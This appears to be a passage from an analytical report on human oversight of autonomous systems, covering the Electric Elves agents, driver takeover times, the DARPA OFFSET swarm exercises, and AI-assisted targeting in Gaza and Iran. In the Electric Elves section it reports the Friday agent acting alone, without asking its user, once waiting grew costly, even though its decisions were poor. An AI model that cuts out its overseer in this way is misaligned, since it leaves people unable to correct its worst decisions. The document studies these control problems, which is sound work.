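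Postponing the deadline can return some decisions to her. In the example with a 10-second mean, suppose the agent has waited 10 seconds and could postpone the deadline so that the penalty for waiting starts again from zero. Its prospects would rise from 6 to 7.47, so postponing is worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is below 1.47. Scerri and colleagues find that postponing helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because extra time makes little difference if the user is prompt or absent. Postponing is harder, though, when the deadline is set by an incoming missile rather than a meeting.

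### What the office trial showed

The new version of Friday calculated its best action for each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting, and it could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half those delays on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the four earlier failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too soon.

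This is good evidence that planned handovers worked better than a fixed time limit in that office. It is weaker evidence about command, since the designers were also users, they had only about ten people to observe, and a badly handled meeting does little harm. The calculations also assumed that a user who replied was always right.

As the designers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked its user more often, because its own mistakes now mattered more. Beyond a certain point it asked less often, because a reply might come too late, and it acted alone even though its decisions were poor. A similar rule in a military system would leave the commander out of the most urgent decisions, including those the machine makes badly.

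Users could limit this by forbidding particular actions. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could require it to ask before doing anything in the last five minutes before a meeting. Users exercised command by setting these limits, which the software treated as absolute even if it rated a forbidden action as best. The users' combined constraints numbered ten and ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible states, but no single user was willing or able to supply that many. Reserving a decision also brings back the original problem, because everyone else must wait while the agent waits for the user's answer.

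The agents also changed how people behaved. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Nobody had told them to do this, and they could have overruled the agent, but they found it easier to adapt. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later review of the project, lists social norms and privacy among the problems the designers had not anticipated.

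The same line of work soon moved closer to military command. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, reported initial results with many drones and a few humans. A piece of software carried each question around the group and either got an answer from a human or made the decision itself.

### How quickly drivers take over

The designers of Electric Elves had to estimate how long people take to reply. For machines that need an answer within seconds, much of the evidence comes from experiments on automated driving. At level 2 of driving automation, the driver must keep watching the road, and at level 3 the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

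*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while drivers with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds in another.

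Much of this variation reflects how much time the drivers had. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when experimenters gave them a long time budget instead of a short one. A slow takeover can be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues explain that people do not respond as fast as they can unless they must, and use any spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their position.

Several other factors changed takeover time by a second or more. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers took over about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They also took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when alerted by a sound or a vibration than by a visual signal alone, although few studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

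*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also finds that alerts help and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, help less. It links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic added about half a second. Both effects are plausible, since other cars give a driver more to check but can also make the situation more urgent.

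### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Many studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before working out what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues divide a takeover into noticing the signal, making sense of it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet into place, and acting. Takeover time covers all five steps only if the driver goes through them in that order, and a frightened driver may brake first.

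Several experiments in the meta-analysis suggest that this happens. Drivers under high mental workload or with little time responded quickly but dangerously, braking hard or steering sharply. Yet tasks that demanded a lot of working memory had no significant effect on mean takeover time, so a driver can be distracted without taking over more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate. Both figures are several times as long as many drivers take to touch the controls, which suggests that a driver needs several more seconds to respond well, though neither figure directly measures understanding. Hawley estimates that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to make a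 harder judgement.

In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) fitted statistical models to 753 simulated takeovers and checked them against 729 more from other experiments. The models accurately captured takeover time, how close, in seconds, drivers came to a collision, and the probability of a crash. The time available, traffic density and previous practice strongly affected performance, while the driver's age, lane and other task explained little. But the models were based on scenes in which two crashed vehicles blocked the driver's lane, so they may not apply when the danger is harder to recognise.

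The distinction also changes the illustrative example. Suppose the person does not understand the situation for the first 8 seconds, so any answer she gives in that time is worth only 6, the same as the agent's. With a mean reply time of 20 seconds, the 5-second window closes before her answer can be better than the agent's. Even with a mean of 10 seconds, the small chance of a better answer between the 8th and 10th seconds does not justify the wait. In both cases the agent should act at once. An agent that counts every reply as worth 10 would keep asking, and it would record the person as having made decisions she did not understand.

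### What a driving simulator can show about command

Nearly all the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may make them slower to respond. But 92 of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, although those drivers matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues accept that simulators may not give accurate times for real roads, and they decline to recommend any general time budget as safe. They are more confident about the direction of the effects.

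Some of those effects should carry over to command. A commander who has practised taking back a decision will probably do it faster, and she will probably notice an audible alert sooner than another icon on a crowded screen. The times themselves carry over less well. A driver takes back one familiar vehicle and can usually see the hazard through the windscreen. Part of the driver's delay comes from putting down a phone and reaching for the wheel, whereas a commander's hands may already be at the keyboard. But she first has to find out which system needs attention, what it has been doing and what the others will do if she intervenes. She may also receive a second request before she has answered the first, which a simulator with one driver and one car cannot test.

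An agent that relied on driving data could therefore badly misjudge how quickly she would reply. If it took 2.72 seconds as her mean reply time, the rule in the example would have it wait up to 37 seconds. If her true mean were 20 seconds, then about one time in six she would not have answered by the end of that wait. The team would then have lost 27 by waiting, nearly three times what her decision was worth.

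## One commander and a hundred robots in the DARPA OFFSET exercises

From 2017 to 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the US military, ran a programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, or OFFSET. The programme aimed to let a small infantry unit use large groups of air and ground robots in a city. Teams led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each built a swarm for one person to direct, and both reported success. But they mainly tested how many robots one person could keep at work, and learned much less about whether that person could notice one robot doing the wrong thing and stop it.

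### Choosing plays instead of steering

DARPA (2021) described the goal as a set of "swarm tactics" that would translate a commander's intent into something autonomous systems could follow. The teams tested their tactics in six field experiments of increasing difficulty. The last took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings.

Printed markers, similar to QR codes, stood in for people and objects such as civilians, enemies, bombs and medics. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter and could disable any robot that came too close, and a robot with the right equipment could disable some of them. A mission could last three and a half hours. The robots first gathered information, then looked for a high-value target and secured it.

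Raytheon's commander worked in a building with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with an icon for each robot. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. For anything else, the commander chose from a menu of tactics, such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist who worked on the system, compares these tactics to the plays an American football quarterback selects and adjusts.

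The commander could name the robots for a play or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher, which picked suitable ones nearby. The robots planned their own routes and tried to get around obstructions. When a drone's battery ran low, it could call for a replacement and fly back. When a robot's camera recognised a marker, the software looked up its meaning and triggered the required response. By starting a phase, the commander therefore approved in advance many actions whose details the software would settle later.

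### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can serve without letting their performance fall too far. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, their account of the Northrop Grumman system, give the standard formula:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone + time each interaction takes) / interaction time

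Suppose a robot can work alone for 180 seconds and each interaction takes 20 seconds. One person can then manage (180 + 20) / 20 = 10 robots. Experiments have produced similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early simulations by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, though the limit depended on the task. Taranta and colleagues cite a range of eight to twelve robots.

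With 100 robots on the same 200-second cycle, the person has only 2 seconds for each, less than the 2.72 seconds drivers took on average to take over a single car. The table shows two ways to close the gap.

| Arrangement | Time left alone | Time per command | Robots per command | Robots served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot at a time | 180 s | 20 s | 1 | 10 |
| Robots that work alone for longer | 1,980 s | 20 s | 1 | 100 |
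| Commands to groups of ten | 180 s | 20 s | 10 | 100 |

The second arrangement requires each robot to operate without help for 33 minutes. The OFFSET drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so they could not have done this unless software arranged the replacements. In the third arrangement, the person gives one command to ten robots, and software has to decide which ten to send, divide the work among them and keep them from colliding. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* reports that workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the person commands groups instead of individuals. OFFSET's engineers used both arrangements.

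The formula leaves out some things that matter for command. It assumes that robots need attention at convenient intervals, but if ten get stuck at once, the last one waits 180 seconds before the person turns to it. A person at full fan-out is also busy every second and has no time to reconsider the aims of the operation. The time a robot can be left alone depends on how well it keeps performing its task, so a robot that is efficiently surveying the wrong building does not seem to need attention.

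### What the workload study found

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with a firm yes. They collected data on two commanders during twelve shifts of the final exercise. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since October 2017, so the results apply to experts.

On the main days of the study, the team set out 81 to 93 physical robots and added at least 30 virtual ones, which the commander directed in the same way. Virtual robots could not block one another and always carried out their tasks, so they probably needed less attention than physical ones. In the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, no commander working alone had 100 physical robots out at once. On 16 November one commander deployed 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes,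 and the count reached 103 only after the team added 30 virtual ones. Two days later the team set out 140 physical robots, but two commanders shared them. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a figure of up to 250 robots deployed at once, but this seems to be the programme's target rather than the number one person directed in these shifts.

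The team estimated each commander's workload using a microphone, a noise meter, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, listening and speaking load, added a figure for visual load, and produced a score out of 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1% (the paper prints 3.2%). That is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite bad weather and failing equipment.

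The percentage is uncertain. No eye tracker fitted with the headset, so the visual figure was an average from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Supervising a swarm of a hundred might well take more visual attention. The noise meter failed in every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. Stress probably made the physical load look too high by raising the commanders' heart rates. These errors are in different directions, and it is impossible to say which was larger.

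The timing of the workload peaks is better evidence, because it can be compared with what the commanders were doing. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander launched nearly everything at once and then tried to free robots that were blocking each other. The commander was overloaded in 16% of estimates during the visit and in fewer than 5% afterwards. The longest overload in the study came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and hardly any robots were moving. Starting a prepared plan added little workload. Commanders found it much harder to select robots one by one, and one felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to select them.

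Workload therefore depended less on the number of robots than on how much of the software was working. This supports the idea behind the fan-out calculation, since one person can manage a hundred robots only while the software handles nearly everything between commands. It also means the commander's workload rises when the software fails, which is when someone most needs to step in.

### The second team and later swarms

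Taranta and colleagues write that in November 2021 one user on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, by sketching gestures on a map. An earlier project under the same DARPA programme manager had needed two people to control fifty drones.

Northrop Grumman divided the work of running the 174 vehicles among several people. A swarm commander set the objectives, made the plan and changed it as the mission went on, while a swarm operator turned the plan into tactics and controlled the vehicles. A health engineer watched the network and diagnosed faults. Taranta and colleagues explain that each role carried as much responsibility as they had found one person could handle without becoming overloaded. Eight or nine others helped in the field.

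Raytheon's team called the person in the headset the commander, but another team member chose the mission plan and the tactics, and might tell the commander to survey a particular building. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, carrying out such an order is control, not command. The exercises are good evidence that one trained person can control a very large swarm, but weaker evidence that the same person can also decide what the swarm is for, because in both teams somebody else did much of that work.

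The exercises are now five years old, and the robots relied on printed markers to identify what they saw. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes a more recent but much smaller field example, in which a US Army troop had 11 drones and one operator could fly three of them together using swarm software. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own system, reports coordinating simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a human keeps the power to override. But simulation can leave out the network failures and grounded drones that took up so much of the commanders' attention at Fort Campbell.

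### Noticing and correcting one wrong action

Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, but not how often a commander missed a robot's mistake or how long it took to correct one. Mission success doesn't show either of these, because a swarm is designed to succeed even when some of its robots fail. Suppose each of 100 robots has a 99% chance of completing a mission without a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The other robots might still find the target, and the mission would count as a success. If the robots were armed, a single mistake could matter more than the mission's success, as with the Patriot shootdowns.

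The exercises did produce some unplanned tests. On 17 November the commander launched a mission in strong winds at 13:31, and drones of an older type began falling almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving the robots' positions, and without them the commander could not issue new tactics. Colleagues were asking for the drones back. Everyone agreed on the recall and the commander had the authority to order it, but the commander could not begin until 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

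On another occasion the commander had even less information, because network delays put the display at least half a minute behind the robots. The team went on assigning tasks anyway. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. Robots inside buildings were out of contact, so the commander could not have stopped them. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network could not carry enough of them. A commander who doubted a robot's identification would usually have had to rely on the software's label, much as the Patriot crews did.

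The team did catch one serious problem with the dispatcher. It assigned real and virtual drones to tasks without distinguishing them, and a real drone taking off unexpectedly could have hurt the safety crew in the launch area. One commander was told to pick out only the virtual drones by hand. This kept the decision with a person, but it was slow and stressful, and commanders said choosing vehicles individually left them no attention for higher-level tasks.

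On 18 November, a second commander shared control of the swarm, and the two each took one side of the town. One felt that this made the work lighter, but the other found it heavier, partly because it was hard to tell which of them had caused something that happened near the boundary. Neither could see the other's tactics until they had been issued. A second commander can halve the number of robots each has to watch, but the two then also have to keep track of each other.

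Adams is more cautious in her interview than in the paper's opening line. She argues that the results support letting one person supervise many delivery or firefighting drones, but calls them a first step and not a final solution. Her reading is fair if regulators want to know whether the job is too tiring. They would need a different experiment to learn whether the supervisor could prevent an accident. In that experiment, some robots would receive wrong instructions, and the researchers would record how many the supervisor caught in time.

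### Sudden changes in swarm size

A commander may also lose track of a swarm because its size keeps changing. At Fort Campbell, markers disabled many robots soon after launch. The longest overload of the 16 November shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied changes in swarm size in two online experiments with 34 participants. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The first experiment used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two from one clip to the next. The second used swarms of 8 to 24 and changed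 the number by up to 16.

Hunt and colleagues compared the workload participants reported after each change in swarm size with their ratings of clips that showed the same number of drones but followed no change. Participants reported the same workload or less after a small increase, as if they had eased into the larger swarm. They reported the same workload or more after a small decrease, as if the effort of watching the larger swarm had not worn off. Neither effect appeared when the swarm changed by eight drones or more, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to a shock that resets the person's attention.

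Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. But when the swarm grew by eight drones at once, participants identified the missing drone less accurately than when it had been that size all along, and when it shrank by eight, they did so more accurately. Participants did not report a rise in workload to match the drop in accuracy after a large increase. If commanders respond in the same way, workload scores like those from Fort Campbell would not show that they had begun to overlook things.

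Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually and removing them in larger groups. The advice is reasonable for a planned handover, but a commander cannot choose how many robots an enemy disables. The evidence is also limited. The participants were members of the public watching short clips of swarms of up to 24 drones, and Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest. Software could often detect a missing drone, and the participants never had to give a drone a task or decide what to do about a fault.

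## Approving machine-made target lists in Gaza

In the OFFSET exercises, a commander chose a task and software worked out how to do it. Targeting software often reverses this order by proposing targets for a person to approve. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, call this a decision-support system, meaning algorithms that suggest solutions a human expert can accept or reject. A Patriot battery in automatic mode selects its own target and can fire without a person's approval. Software that only recommends targets still needs that approval, so it raises a different problem from the one in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons. The approver has formal authority over every strike but may know too little about each one to make a real decision.

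The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Most public information about it comes from anonymous officers or the military itself.

### What the officers said

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said an AI system called Lavender marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. According to Fortune (2024), the system reportedly gave each person a score from 1 to 100.

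The investigation also described a second program called Where's Daddy?, which, The Conversation explains, alerted the military when a man marked as a target returned home, often to his family. A wrong entry on the list could therefore lead to the deaths of a whole household.

By this account, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and having "zero added value as a human". The sources knew of an internal check that had found errors in about 10% of cases. Two of them said that early in the war the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. On several occasions it had authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior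 commander.

### What the military said

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Commanders must then weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and the IDF said they do not make these assessments for whole categories of target. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

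The military gave a similar account of Habsora, or the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other objects as targets, rather than people. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises the military's June 2024 explanation that analysts investigate each suggestion independently and an authorised officer approves it. The military added that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

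Much of the IDF's reply is compatible with what the officers said, because it described the army's rules rather than what officers did in practice. The IDF could require an independent examination even if some people spent only 20 seconds on it. But the accounts conflict on whether software rated how likely a person was to be a militant, and on whether the army set a fixed number of acceptable civilian deaths. The IDF also did not explain in its reply how a person gets into the database.

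### What remains unconfirmed

Nobody outside the military has audited the 10% error rate, and the sources did not establish publicly how large the sample was or what counted as an error. The 20-second figure comes from testimony and may not have been typical. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They also think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

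The Guardian's article did not independently confirm the claims, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper. Fortune could not verify them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

Both sides agree that a database existed and that a person had to approve each strike. *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Six insiders' accounts of their own work are good evidence that some approvals were perfunctory, particularly when the accounts reflect badly on the insiders themselves, but they cannot establish how many were.

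### What an approver needs to know

Before consenting, an officer would need to know several things about a target:

- whether the person at the address is the person in the database, and not a relative using his phone
- what evidence makes him a lawful target, and how old it is
- who else is in the building now
- what the strike would achieve, and whether that justifies the harm expected
- how often the software is wrong about people like him

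The IDF's directives require much the same. Checking that a target is male answers none of these questions, though it catches one kind of obvious mistake. If 10% of the 37,000 entries were wrong, and one in twenty of those 3,700 people was a woman, the check would remove 185 entries. The error rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%.

The less time an approver has, the less they can find out about a target. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an officer with 20 seconds has an E (the probability of becoming informed) close to zero, and a later investigator can learn almost nothing from the officer's approval about whether the target was lawful.

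More time would not help an officer who could see only what the software had used. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* describes a Human Rights Watch analysis that found military publications suggesting that analysts could link a person to an armed group through social connections, shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone and address, though the organization cautioned that it did not know exactly what data went into Lavender. People who have lost their homes also change addresses and borrow phones. An approver who relies on the same signals as the software will repeat its mistakes, as the Patriot crews did when they relied on their display.

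### How settings decide most cases in advance

A system that scores people needs a threshold, the score above which a name goes on the list. Suppose the system scores 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom are fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Others listed | Length of list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,500 | 190 | 2,690 | 7% |
| 80 | 4,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 19% |
| 70 | 4,500 | 2,850 | 7,350 | 39% |

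Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 adds 4,660 names, and 57% of them are wrong. An approver who sees one name at a time cannot notice the change. An error rate measured at one threshold also does not apply at a lower one, so the reported 10% may not have stayed accurate even if it was accurate when measured.

A limit on civilian deaths works the same way. If an analyst expects a strike to kill 12 civilians, the strike passes under a limit of 15 and fails under a limit of 5, whatever the approver thinks. The law requires somebody to weigh those deaths against the value of killing this particular man. With a fixed limit, a commander has done the weighing once, for every junior operative, before anyone knows who they are, which amounts to a standing approval if the two officers' account is right.

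The more targets a military demands, the less time its officers can spend on each. Ten officers working eight hours have 48 minutes for each of 100 targets but less than 5 minutes for each of 1,000. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said a machine had produced 100 candidate targets in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, where the military had previously produced 50 a year.

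No public evidence shows a formal daily quota in the later war, but there are reports of political pressure for more targets. Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını* (2026) summarises a +972 investigation, which reported that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet after 48 hours that the military had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000 and, when Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had. By the 35th day the military had announced that it had struck 15,000 targets, an average of about 430 a day.

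Larger numbers have circulated since, and some are doubtful. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata* reports that the arms company Elbit Systems showed a slide crediting an Israeli battle-management program with 850,000 "real-time" intelligence targets by the end of 2025, which would be about 1,000 a day. Elbit then said the figure counted activity in the system, not enemy targets or attacks. The executive who presented the figure said a human makes the final decision on each attack. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, replied that nobody could properly vet 1,000 targets a day and that even 50 would be difficult.

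If the officers' account is accurate, the people approving strikes lost real authority both to the software and to whoever set the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths. Lavender is usually described as a machine that decides whom to kill, which leaves out the commanders' role. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. He is right that approving each strike separately can hide a single decision made beforehand, but proving that this was the purpose would require the orders, which are secret.

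### Experiments on automation bias

Most research on automation bias has involved pilots and other civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

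In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They were more likely to change it if the adviser was well tested and less likely if they had done well during practice.

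People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI had a 25% predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a short introductory course could make officers more likely to defer to the software.

The experiment is better evidence that people rely on AI than that they are wrong to do so. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by taking advice, and some participants who changed their answers were correcting a mistake.

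Kahn and colleagues addressed part of this problem by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covered only AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

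| Measure | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and this held after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training. Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this because the cadets volunteered, they took the survey three years after the public did, and an academy selects its students.

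The last row shows under-trust as far more common than over-trust in both groups, but the gap is probably exaggerated. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 1,592 rounds for the public, about as many as they would get by counting every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%). Some of the people recorded as rejecting good advice may have kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

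Trusting software too little can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Routinely overruling software is therefore no safer than routinely obeying it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A system that is right nine times in ten could therefore make its errors harder to catch.

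The problem is probably worse in an operation like the one the Israeli officers described than in the experiments. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and nobody was demanding more targets. The officers reportedly started from the machine's answer and had orders that let them adopt it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias because the organisation is at fault if it instructs staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

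### AI-supported targeting in the war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how Maven turns a detected threat into a targeting plan and gives a commander options. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

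The pace of strikes in the Iran war is better documented than the checking of targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated that American strikes had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. US Central Command had reported just over 6,000 targets by then, so at that rate the total after a month would have been closer to 10,000. O'Connor's higher figure may include Israeli strikes.

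A spokesman for Central Command told Bloomberg that AI helps soldiers "make smarter decisions faster", but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. There are no public figures for how long anyone spent on a target or how many proposals they refused. In a comparison from before the war, Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both handled the same number of targets, staff time per target fell to about one-hundredth. Whether that is dangerous depends on how many of the people no longer needed had been checking data rather than just copying it between systems.

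Early in the campaign, a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, puts the deaths at more than 165, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. People familiar with the findings said the coordinates were out of date. Satellite images show the school had been separated from a neighbouring military site since about 2017.

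This does not show that AI chose the school, and an outdated database could have caused the same strike without AI. But approval exists to catch this kind of mistake, and recent satellite images would have revealed it.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, also objects that these systems produce as many high-value targets as possible but do not assess whether faster and heavier strikes will win the war. Commanders have to judge that, and he thinks leaders mistook the speed of the strikes for success.

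### Whether the software could protect civilians

The case for targeting software is that it can check more than a tired analyst can. It could compare every set of coordinates with the latest satellite image, flag a school next to the target or find a report that contradicts the others. The Minab strike is a strong example, since a program that looked for changes to buildings might have stopped it. The Israeli military likewise presents its tools as a way to improve intelligence and reduce mistakes.

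Whether the software does this depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. If it cuts the work on each target by 90%, the same staff can examine each one ten times as thoroughly or approve ten times as many. RUSI accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but concludes that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for the monitoring group Airwars, tries to measure the effect in an earlier war. It examines US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm, which rose. But according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026), the Pentagon also made strikes easier to authorise in 2017, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and required less certainty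 about civilian casualties. The new rules, the software or both could have caused the rise, and the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a man in the vehicle, lost his right arm, and the two friends with him died. He said they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim. If he is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected the vehicle but provided no information about who was in it.

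A fair test would compare strikes with and without the software, under the same rules and in similar places. For each strike, investigators would need to know who or what proposed the target, how long the reviewer spent on it, what the reviewer could see, how many civilian deaths analysts expected and how many people died. They would also need the proposals that reviewers rejected. Researchers can't get much of this information even when they ask, and US Africa Command has stopped giving casualty estimates for its strikes in Somalia.

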